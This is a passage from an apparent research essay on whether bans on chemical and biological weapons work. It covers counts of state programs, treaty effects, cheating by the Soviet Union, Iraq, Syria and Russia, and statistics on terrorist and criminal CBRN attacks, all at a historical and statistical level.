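Errors like these can spread from one list to another. The China entry relied on a web page of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. Our World in Data (2026) compiles its state-by-state data partly from a list by the same center.

By Poor Toulabi's dates, seven states had active biological weapons programs in the mid-1960s, six in both 1977 and 1989, and four in 2010, excluding China, whose status he could not determine. The ban therefore made little visible difference to the number when it took effect. The number of states with chemical weapons fell much more, from fourteen in 1989 (assuming that four with unknown starting dates already had them) to four in 2010.

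Poor Toulabi counts four states with biological programs in 2010: Russia, North Korea, Egypt and Israel. He keeps a program on his list until there is evidence that it ended. Cross and Carus leave out Egypt and Israel because the reports about them are old, and they object to assuming that an old intention has continued. So the current number is two or four, depending on whose rule one uses.

### What secrecy does to the counts

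American officials used to badly overcount chemical and biological weapons programs. In 1990 Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney said that 23 foreign countries had confirmed or suspected chemical warfare programs, and a year later he predicted that 30 countries would have chemical weapons by 2000. Poor Toulabi's data show that five did. Libya's long-suspected biological program turned out not to exist, and Iraq had ended its weapons programs about a decade before the United States invaded in 2003 to remove them.

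Intelligence agencies have also misjudged the size of very large programs. Western governments had almost no idea of the extent of Japan's biological program during the Second World War, and the United States grossly underestimated the Soviet one as the Cold War was ending. Cross and Carus say that only the United States and Egypt ever admitted to a biological weapons capability while their programs were running.

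The two errors affect different periods. Historians can check an old allegation against archives, and a government that replaces a fallen regime may open its files. A program that began five years ago has not yet had this scrutiny, so counts for recent years are more likely to be too low than counts for the 1970s. Some of the apparent decline in biological programs may therefore reflect programs not yet discovered. The decline in chemical weapons is much more certain, because international inspectors verified the destruction of the declared stockpiles.

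The American compliance reports have the same weakness, since the U.S. Department of State (2024) relies on evidence from the intelligence agencies. The reports' coverage also changes between editions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia was the only country profiled under the biological ban in the 2018 edition, and that the 2019 edition added several others. A count of the profiles would have shown a jump in suspected violators even if no government had changed what it was doing.

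### A poor man's atomic bomb?

In the 1980s American officials often called chemical and biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb." If they were right, states would seek these weapons when they could not get nuclear ones and lose interest once they could. Horowitz and Narang tested this with a hazard model, which estimates how much a given condition changes a state's chance of starting a program in any year. They found that having nuclear weapons cut the chance of starting a chemical or biological program almost to zero, and concluded that nuclear weapons had satisfied the demand for the other two.

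Poor Toulabi found a simpler explanation. In their own data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, and five of the nine already had biological weapons, so they could not then start those programs. When he ran the same model on his own data, the effect disappeared. A hazard ratio of 1 means no effect, and his estimates for nuclear weapons ran from about 0.8 to 2.4, none statistically distinguishable from 1. He found only two states, Israel and Iraq, whose officials had described a chemical or biological program as a stopgap until they had nuclear weapons.

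*Who Pursues the Bomb* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues) gives another reason to doubt that states see these weapons as versions of the same thing. It found that a leader's place of study abroad has contrasting effects on whether a state pursues nuclear weapons and whether it pursues chemical and biological ones.

Nuclear weapons help explain why some rich states gave up biological weapons. Britain, France and the United States all did so after deciding that nuclear weapons were enough. Because they lost little, their example is weak evidence about whether a state would give up a weapon it needed.

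### Domestic enemies and foreign rivals

Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist, has argued that governments also want chemical and biological weapons for use against their own opponents. Rhodesia and South Africa are good examples. Their white minority governments ran small programs aimed at insurgents and political enemies, and closed them as majority rule approached, partly to keep the weapons from their successors. Poor Toulabi studied which combinations of conditions regularly accompany the start or end of a program, and found that four states stopped possessing chemical weapons at the time of a regime change: Myanmar, Rhodesia, South Africa and Yugoslavia.

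Koblentz's explanation does not hold generally, though. In Poor Toulabi's hazard model, domestic unrest had no significant effect on the chance of starting a chemical program and was associated with a lower chance of starting a biological one. But where the explanation does apply, restraint by foreign states matters little, because a government that wants poison for use against guerrillas won't care much whether its neighbors have signed a treaty.

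Poor Toulabi's analysis is also relevant to the fear that one state's restraint tempts another to cheat. It lists 14 starts of chemical weapons pursuit, but three of them (Canada in 1946, Egypt in 1974 and France in 1988) were states moving down from possession to research. In six of the other 11, the state had a long-standing rival that already had chemical weapons, so it was responding to the rival's weapons rather than to restraint.

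This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis covers only states that started or ended a program. It leaves out every state that faced an armed rival and never built the weapons, so it can't show how much an armed rival raises the risk that a state will build them. Cross and Carus add that no state threatened by the programs alleged to exist today has started one of its own.

The Soviet Union is the hard case because it kept its enormous biological program after joining the ban. American restraint did not create that program, which Poor Toulabi's list dates to 1935, but may have made the program seem more valuable.

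### What the treaties changed

Britain gave up its biological program in the 1950s, France in 1967 and Canada in 1969, and the United States announced in 1969 that it would do so. All four decisions came before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Iraq dropped its first attempt in 1978 because the project was going badly, and its defeat in the Gulf War ended the second. Rhodesia and South Africa stopped their programs as their regimes ended.

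Poor Toulabi concludes that the treaty did not directly lead any state to give up biological weapons, though the prospect of a ban influenced the American and Canadian decisions. If Richard Guthrie is right to give the treaty a large share of the credit, most of it must be for programs that nobody started, which a list of programs would not include.

The hazard model can at least compare members with non-members. Poor Toulabi estimates that members of the biological ban were about 80% less likely than other states to start a biological program, and that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were about 90% less likely to start a chemical one. But this comparison has the selection problem that von Stein raised about IMF rules. The chemical estimate is also hard to interpret because Poor Toulabi's list contains no new chemical program among members or non-members after 1993, when the convention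 opened for signature, so something was discouraging non-members too.

There is better evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention ended existing programs. Poor Toulabi counts five states that stopped possessing chemical weapons when they joined: China, India, Libya, South Korea and the United States. Part of this result comes from his definitions, which count declaring a stockpile for supervised destruction as giving it up. He dates the American renunciation to 1997, although the United States was already destroying its stockpile by then. The treaty's clearest contribution was to let other governments check that the weapons were gone.

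South Korea is the best example in the data for the view that treaties mainly disarm those who obey them. It gave up its chemical weapons in 1997, while North Korea stayed outside the treaty and kept its own. Feulner warned about this situation, but North Korea is not known to have attacked the South with chemical weapons since. South Korea is allied with the United States, so its experience does not show that a state without a powerful ally could safely do the same.

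Feulner's wider forecast was less accurate. He expected five states to build up their stocks. According to Poor Toulabi's dates, Iran and Iraq had already given theirs up in 1991, six years before Feulner wrote, and Libya did so in 2004. Syria and North Korea still had theirs in 2010.

### Useless or taboo?

Cross and Carus think states have mostly avoided biological weapons because they are of little use in war. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use on record, and the smaller attempts achieved little or nothing. Several programs began because an influential scientist argued for one, with only a vague idea of how an army would use the weapons. Cross and Carus accept that norms play a part, but they think states readily sign away weapons that seem useless. They reject the view that the lack of interest comes from a taboo, which they find best expressed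 in Michelle Bentley's *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2024). In the 1990s, another political scientist, Richard Price, had written about a similar taboo on chemical weapons.

States would leave a weapon unused whether it was useless or forbidden, so the rarity of use doesn't show which reason mattered. Cross and Carus offer a better test. They say that the norm has come under increasing challenge in recent years but the number of programs has not risen, so the norm was probably not what kept the number down. The logic is reasonable, but the data are poor because, as Cross and Carus also say, intelligence agencies mostly can't detect covert biological programs, especially small ones. If a weaker norm had led a few governments to start programs in the past decade, the count would probably look the same.

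Some governments' behavior is easier to explain by a taboo than by the weapons' poor performance. Under an agreement with South Korea, the inspectors in The Hague refer to it only as "an unnamed state party" when they mention its former program. In the 1960s, Canada's government worried about what the public would think if it learned of the country's weapons research. Governments are not usually embarrassed to have owned a weapon that merely worked badly, though South Korea may also have military reasons for its silence.

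Chemical weapons are a better test because they have worked in war. Iraq used more than 100,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s, and they helped it hold off much larger Iranian forces. Yet the number of states with chemical weapons fell from 14 to four in about 20 years, which suggests that usefulness was not all that mattered.

The comparison is confounded because the Cold War ended in the same period, several regimes fell, and armies with good conventional weapons had less need of gas. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, describes a general view that chemical weapons have little military use, but points out that they have killed thousands of people since 1993. Still, limited military usefulness explains the record on biological weapons much better than the record on chemical ones, where the treaty and the stigma probably contributed.

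The United States decided to give up its biological weapons three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, so the treaty itself added little restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) notes that some critics believe arms control does little to restrain America's adversaries and too much to restrain American forces. For biological weapons, the second claim is mostly wrong.

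But this also limits what the biological record can show about AI. Governments and companies want advanced AI badly, and few of the states on these lists gave up something they valued that much. The record is a better guide to narrow rules, such as one against AI help with biological weapons.

The explanation also matters for the future. If states avoid biological weapons because the weapons work badly, they may reconsider if technology makes them work better, whereas a taboo might survive that change. Cross and Carus don't expect the problem to arise. They note that enormous progress in the life sciences has brought no known increase in state programs, and they think COVID-19 made uncontrollable germs look even less attractive. But if they are right that usefulness matters more than norms, continued restraint depends heavily on that forecast being correct.

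## What the states that cheated gained

The objection that restrictions disarm only those who obey them is strongest when a government accepts a ban and then breaks it. The Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria and Russia have all done this with chemical or biological weapons. The relevant questions in each case are whether the weapons helped the cheater, how soon others found out, what consequences the cheater faced, and whether the states that kept the rules were worse off than they would have been without any.

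### The Soviet germ program

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. No treaty required this, and Nixon did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same. The military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement submitted to Congress (Leitenberg, 2014).

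Nixon kept research on vaccines, detection and protection, along with the chemical and nuclear stockpiles. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that the United States would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Leitenberg dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a massive expansion of its biological weapons program to the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The older program had used germs found in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes how the new one was meant to improve on them with genetic engineering, then a very young technique. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, spread across the ministries of defense, agriculture and health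 and a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Several were plants meant to begin mass production if a major war with the United States looked likely. By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

Western governments suspected fairly early that the Soviet Union was violating the ban. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but the United States doubted this from the start, and in 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of a violation. But Western governments missed the scale of the Soviet effort. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Cross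 and Carus report that a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

It is hard to find a military gain from the Soviet germ weapons. The delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were therefore Europe and China. Cross and Carus say so little is known about any Soviet doctrine for these weapons that the army may never have worked out how to use them on a battlefield. The program also could not deter anyone while it was secret, because deterrence requires the other side to know about the weapon.

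Signing the treaty let the Soviet Union pose as law-abiding. Its propaganda continued to accuse the United States of using biological weapons, a campaign that had begun in 1949. Leitenberg calls all these accusations fabrications. The diplomatic benefit was real but small for such a large program.

Moscow also suffered little for cheating. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government up to fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 under American pressure, but left the officials who had run it in their posts. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, then let the negotiations drag on until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to visits when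 Leitenberg wrote. Western governments even paid to convert the civilian facilities to peaceful work, though this did give them access to the sites. Leitenberg thinks that almost nothing spread from the program to other countries.

The timing fits the idea that American restraint tempted the Soviet Union to cheat, but Zilinskas also points to other causes, including the way the Soviet military chose its weapons and the poor state of Soviet biology. Biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country found they could do so by "playing the military card." The documents that would show how much each cause mattered are still classified.

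After Nixon's announcement, and until 1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its program. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this deception did not affect Moscow's decision, and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee documents he obtained. If he is wrong, Soviet leaders may have thought they were matching a rival who was cheating, which is a different problem from restraint inviting an attack.

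The United States lost the ability to reply in kind when it gave up its germ weapons, and its analysts may have found it harder to recognize someone else's program without a working one of their own. If war had broken out in Europe, NATO troops might have faced germs they had not prepared for. But the Reagan administration's behavior suggests that it didn't miss the weapons. It believed Moscow was violating the ban, and it resumed making chemical weapons in 1987, but it never tried to revive the germ program.

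The ban came after Nixon's decision, so it required the United States to give up little. Its lack of on-site verification mattered more. Leitenberg notes that Britain's draft treaty included such verification, and that the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. Without the ban, Moscow would probably have built much the same program, and nobody would have had grounds to demand that it stop.

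### Iraq

Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using chemical and biological weapons in war but not owning them. In 1983 it began using mustard gas against Iranian troops, and it later added nerve agents. In March 1988 its forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people.

Gas helped Iraq on the battlefield, and Iraq faced almost no penalty for using it during the war with Iran. UN investigators confirmed the use in 1984, and the Security Council named Iraq as the user in a March 1986 statement, but the Council imposed no sanctions. The United States and several other governments were helping Iraq because they feared an Iranian victory.

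Iran's experience is the best evidence in this history for critics of restrictions. When the attacks began, Iran had no gas to reply with and little protective equipment, and tens of thousands of its soldiers were injured. It concluded that the rule would not protect it and started its own chemical program during the war.

The Geneva Protocol had not disarmed Iran, however, because it let members build and keep chemical weapons. So Iran was a victim of weak enforcement. Without the Protocol, it would probably have been no safer, and it would have lost the UN investigations, which were among the few things that counted in its favor abroad.

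Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the cease-fire after the Gulf War required it to. Before the war, it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it did not use these or its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition. In January 1991, Secretary of State James Baker had warned Iraq that using such weapons would bring vengeance and the end of the regime. Baker later wrote that President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to retaliate with chemical or nuclear weapons.

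This is useful but inconclusive evidence on Feulner's argument that only gas deters gas. Iraq had gassed an enemy that could do little in return, then held back against one that could destroy its government by conventional means. But the United States still owned chemical weapons in 1991, and Saddam Hussein could not have known that Bush had ruled out using them.

The cease-fire terms required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, supervised by a new UN inspection body, the Special Commission. Iraq admitted to large chemical stocks but denied having had an offensive biological program. The inspectors gradually gathered evidence of imports that civilian work could not explain, and in July 1995 Iraq conceded that it had produced biological agents. A month later Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it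 had put the agents into weapons. The inspectors destroyed the main production plant in 1996.

The inspectors worked in a defeated country under sanctions, with far wider powers than any arms control treaty provides, and they still needed four years to establish the basic facts. But they did find the program, and Iraq did not rebuild it.

Iraq eventually suffered enormously under sanctions, which lasted until the American invasion of 2003. The sanctions began after Iraq invaded Kuwait and continued because it concealed its weapons programs, so they were hardly a penalty for gassing Iranians and Kurds. A government deciding in 1983 whether to use gas would have had no reason to expect any of this.

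### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention that October as an alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

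By then government forces were already using chlorine, which Syria could keep because it has many civilian uses. In 2016 and 2017, a joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) attributed four attacks to the government. An OPCW team then took over and had attributed another five by early 2023. The nine included a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people.

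Independent counts are far higher. In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war, about 98% of them by the government and its allied forces. About nine in ten came after Ghouta. The figures differ partly because the official teams investigated few incidents and demanded strong evidence for each. Nine is therefore best read as a minimum, and 336 as an estimate that depends on how much one trusts witnesses and local medical staff.

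Syria had also kept some of its older arsenal. According to the United Nations, from 2014 onward the OPCW was never able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. While Bashar al-Assad was in power, it had only suspicions. After he fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reports that by September 2025 they had found traces of nerve agents at one site and had information about more than 100 other locations that might have been involved.

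In May 2026 the new authorities located raw materials and munitions, including types like those used at Ghouta, and they later found another production facility. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to a Reuters report in The Algemeiner, *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a state news agency story, reports that Syria has since handed over about 100,000 documents on the old program.

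Gas helped Assad locally. In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, a besieged town near Damascus, and within about a day the rebels there agreed to leave. But his recovery in the war owed much more to Russian air power and allied militias than to gas, and the weapons he had hidden did not prevent his fall in 2024.

Syria's punishment was slow and modest. The United States struck a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck Syria again in 2018 with Britain and France. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights only in April 2021, more than seven years after it joined. They restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances," according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Feulner was right that Security Council vetoes would protect violators. In 2017 Russia vetoed sanctions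 on Syria and then the renewal of the joint mission that had been assigning blame for chemical attacks.

Syria used the advantage it gained by cheating against Syrian civilians and rebels, who had no chemical weapons to give up, rather than against a state that had given up its own. These people would have been in more danger without the treaty, because Assad would have kept the 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons he gave up. No later attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta in 2013. The removal of most of the arsenal probably helped, although fear of American strikes may explain part of the difference.

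### Russia

Russia declared the largest chemical stockpile of any country, about 40,000 tonnes, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of it. In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to Skripal, died that July after coming into contact with the same agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. In 2020 they found a related agent in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader.

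The OPCW did not say who was responsible in either case. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for Salisbury, and in December 2025 a public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have authorized the attack. Russia denies involvement in both poisonings.

Verifying declared stocks does little to catch a state that keeps a poison for assassinations, because the amounts are tiny. The Novichok poisonings of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020 came to light within weeks. Both attacks failed to kill their targets, though Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. They may still have frightened other defectors and dissidents. After Salisbury, more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats, and the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals.

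The main chemical used in Ukraine is CS, a tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it for policing but prohibits it as a method of warfare, as OPCW (2025) notes in announcing its second finding of CS on the Ukrainian front. The first finding came in November 2024 and the third in June 2025, when the OPCW reported CS in grenades, soil and plants from near a border guard observation post.

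None of the three reports identifies who used the gas. The inspectors' mandate was to establish whether grenades were present on the front line, not where they came from, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Some governments criticized even this limited work. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024), the Director-General defended the team's methods and declined to reopen arguments over Syria, Salisbury and Navalny.

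By November 2024 Ukraine had counted at least 4,600 Russian uses of chemicals since the 2022 invasion, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favors tougher measures against Russia (FDD 2024). Most allegations involve riot control agents, but some involve chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia was increasing its use of chemicals, and the Dutch defense minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to it.

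The most recent finding comes from Ukraine's own 79-page investigation, which blames Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. The OPCW published it in November 2026 at Ukraine's request. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, and that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report. Russia's envoy said the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, and Moscow also accuses Ukraine of using riot control agents. The OPCW's confirmed findings establish only that the gas was present, so the case against Russia depends on Ukrainian and allied evidence, which is considerable.

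Tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire, so it probably has some tactical value, but there is no sign that it has moved the front much. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for its invasion, so it had little more to lose by using tear gas, and the additional penalties have been small. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, and Western governments sanctioned some of the units and officials involved.

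Of the states discussed here, Ukraine comes closest to fitting the critics' claim that bans mainly disarm those who obey them. The ban forbids it to use tear gas in battle, but has not stopped Russia from using it every week. This puts Ukraine at a disadvantage, but probably a small one, because tear gas would not change the balance of a war fought with drones and artillery. Openly using gas would also make it much harder for the governments that arm Ukraine to keep doing so.

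### Exposure and punishment

How long a violation stayed hidden depended mostly on whether anyone had used the weapon:

| Violation | Start | Confirmed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ program under the ban | 1975 | 1989 | A defector |
| Iraqi gas attacks on Iran | 1983 | 1984 | UN investigators |
| Iraqi concealment of its germ program | 1991 | 1995 | UN inspectors, then a defector |
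| Syrian concealment of its arsenal | 2013 | 2026 | A change of government |
| Syrian chlorine attacks | 2014 | 2016 | UN and OPCW investigators |
| Nerve agent attack in Salisbury | 2018 | 2018 | British police and scientists, then OPCW laboratories |

A secret stockpile is harder to detect than an attack because it need not leave victims, witnesses or samples. The kind of secret arming that Coe and Vaynman model was evidently hard to catch in the Soviet Union and Syria, and outsiders learned the truth only when someone inside the program or the government changed sides.

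Defenders of bans rightly reply that a ban gives other states a legal ground for acting on what they learn. Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow close its program because Moscow had promised not to have one. Had the weapons been lawful, a defector's story would have been useful intelligence but little basis for such a demand. Syria's accession put inspectors in the country and left a record of unanswered questions that the OPCW could take up again after Assad fell.

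But exposure often led to very little. Governments punished violations when it suited their other aims. In the 1980s they wanted to keep Iran from winning its war with Iraq, and in 1990 they wanted Gorbachev to succeed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members suspend a violator's rights and refer grave cases to the Security Council, but Russia has a veto there. The National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that democracies play down violations fits Iraq in the 1980s very well. It fits the Soviet case less well, because Western leaders did keep pressing Moscow, though mostly in private.

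Weak punishment is a good reason to expect more cheating, but it does not by itself show that a ban leaves compliant states worse off. That depends on what they gave up to comply. Iran gave up nothing under the Geneva Protocol, the United States had given up its germ weapons before the ban on them, and Ukraine forgoes tear gas. The more serious worry is that the Soviet Union concealed its program for 14 years. No European war tested whether nuclear deterrence would have prevented the use of those weapons. If it had failed, NATO armies would have learned the program's true size only when they were attacked.

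## How often non-state actors obtained and used such weapons

Terrorists and criminals never promised to give up these weapons, and the penalty for holding a banned chemical is unlikely to deter someone already planning a murder. If restrictions don't stop such people, those who wanted chemical or biological weapons should have obtained them fairly often.

The best public count comes from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland. START keeps three databases on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The event database lists ideologically motivated plots and attacks, the actor database lists individual perpetrators, and a newer, smaller one lists purely criminal events. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, earlier lists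 were mostly narrow or out of date, and most treated every source as equally reliable. START last updated the event database at the end of 2024.

### Rare, mostly chemical, and often in wars

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events involving such weapons from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. That is about 17 events a year worldwide, about eight of them attacks or attempts. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents seek such weapons, cites START's general terrorism database, in which 433 of 181,691 incidents between 1970 and 2017, or 0.24%, involved them.

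Of the 284 attacks, 83.5% involved chemicals and only 28 were biological. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces. Toxins can kill, but they don't spread from person to person as an infection can.

Other counts of biological attacks are also low. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015, about one a year of each. It also cites other estimates, which range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Much of that tenfold range probably arises because people count different things, since some of these lists include hoaxes and threats.

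The yearly number of events has varied widely, partly because one determined group can raise it for several years. Events became less common after about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Three surges in attacks were each largely the work of one organization: the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017.

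At least 122 of the attacks, or 43%, took place during an active insurgency. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable place to work than terrorist cells. Restrictions on chemicals are also weaker in these conflicts because they depend on police to enforce them. Yet insurgents have shown very little serious interest in biological weapons.

### What counts as success

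The "success" column in Binder's table of ideologies gives the share of events that were attacks or attempted attacks. It is 100% for anti-abortion extremists, 68% for left-wing groups, 35% for Islamists and 9% for the right wing. A chemical release that hurts nobody therefore counts as a success, as does an attempt that fails outright. A plotter who has made a deadly poison counts as a failure if police arrest him before he tries to use it.

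The column also depends on which plots become public. All 22 anti-abortion events are attacks, probably because the extremists' abandoned plans never reached a newspaper or a court.

A more useful count would show how many cases reached each step between wanting a weapon and killing many people with it. For an earlier version of the event database, START's coders sorted cases into seven levels, from a plot through attempted acquisition and possession to use. Binder's report only separates attacks from other events, so it does not show how many people obtained a working weapon.

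For biological agents, an older study, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, last revised 2001), fills that gap. Carus investigated every allegation he could find from the twentieth century. He found 54 alleged terrorist cases but could substantiate only 27, of which 13 were threats or hoaxes.

| Step reached | All such weapons, ideological motive, 1990–2024 (Binder) | Biological agents, terrorists, 1900–2000 (Carus) |
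|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed or recorded case | 593 | 27 |
| Obtained the agent | Not published | 8 |
| Used it or tried to | 284 | 5 |
| Injured someone | 159 | 1 |
| Killed someone | 65 | 0 |

Carus's study includes only one confirmed terrorist attack that harmed people. The attack made about 751 people ill and killed none. The study ends before the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five.

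Of the 284 attacks, 65 were fatal, or 23%. Binder gives the share as 31.3%, which would be right for 208 attacks, and he does not explain the difference. For another 28 attacks, it is unclear from public information whether anyone died, so the true share lies between 23% and 33%. The agents killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about 16 a year, and injured at least 5,845. The 546 died from the effects of the agent, so the total should exclude people killed by an accompanying explosion.

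*A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) gives a partial count for the United States, covering 88 events from 1990 to 2013. The perpetrators obtained an agent in 53 of them and used it in 47. The other 35 were plots or failed attempts to get one. If that is typical, most people who fall short of an attack do so before they obtain an agent. But START assumed that every attacker had gone through the earlier steps, and the agent could be an ordinary industrial chemical.

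By the end of 2024 the American total had risen to 125 events, 49 of them attacks. Almost all the growth was in cases that never reached an attack, perhaps because police stopped more plots or more of the plots they stopped became public.

Having an agent is also not the same as having a weapon. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, explain that a weapon needs some means of delivering the agent to its victims, which is often harder for a non-state actor than getting the agent. They conclude that no non-state actor had unequivocally carried out an attack of mass destruction, meaning one with catastrophic effects beyond those of all but the largest conventional attacks. They name three that came closest:

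- Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed 12 people;
- a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, with hundreds of casualties;
- the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand.

The last belongs on the list only if it was sabotage, as the plant's owner claimed and most others reject.

A record with no clear catastrophe rules out only a very high risk. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 8% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 35 years without one.

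### Criminals killed more people than expected

The event database leaves out attacks with a purely criminal motive, which are the best evidence that ordinary people can obtain and use such weapons. In the actor database, Binder finds 12 individuals who each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably did not.

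These deaths can't be compared directly with the 546, because the actor database goes back to 1932. The criminal event database allows a better comparison. Its 71 events, nearly all from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Ideological attackers injured at least 5,845 people over 35 years, so criminals seem to injure people at a higher rate, even though START's list of criminal attacks is still a prototype.

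Carus found the same for biological agents. All ten confirmed deaths in his study came from crimes, in which the killer usually knew the victim. He confirmed that criminals used or tried to use biological agents in 16 cases, and terrorists in only five.

START's *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (2014), a brief on who might attack the United States over the following decade, described the prominence of criminal groups as surprising because researchers had hardly mentioned them. It added that criminals who hurt many people at once often did so because they did not know or did not care about the wider consequences. Some of the criminals in Binder's data poisoned members of the public to get back at an employer or a business rival, endangering far more people than an attack on one enemy would have.

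In the same START brief, the research team's expert judgment, statistical models and a survey of outside specialists all ranked jihadist groups as the main threat. The brief singled out al-Qaeda and two of its affiliates. The next surge in attacks came from another jihadist group, the Islamic State, largely in the wars it was fighting.

Criminal poisonings support the critics on small attacks. Many poisons have everyday uses, and a person who wants to kill a few people can often get one without breaking any rule on weapons. In the test for a good restriction, *b* is therefore low for such people, because the rules on weapons rarely stop them. But the 12 perpetrators killed 203 people, an average of 17 each, which is far from a catastrophe. That people without much education can kill on this scale does not show that they could make a germ weapon or nerve gas, or use either effectively against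 a city.

Insiders were involved in many of the criminal cases. According to Binder, the few people who pursued or used sophisticated biological agents were criminals with inside access. Screening laboratory staff may therefore matter more than one would expect from the small number of biological attacks.

### What the counts miss

All of these figures come from public sources, which are better in some countries than in others. The United States accounts for 17% of attacks in the event database, 21% of all events, 35% of the individuals in the actor database and 62% of the criminal events. Its share rises as the data depend more on court records. Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts are relatively open, though there may also be more perpetrators there.

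The same problem affects comparisons of how often plots turn into attacks. In the United States, 39% of recorded events reached an attack or attempt, compared with 81% in Iraq, 84% in Cambodia and 96% in China. Police in Iraq and Cambodia may have stopped fewer plots during their wars, but it is also likely that most failed plots went unrecorded.

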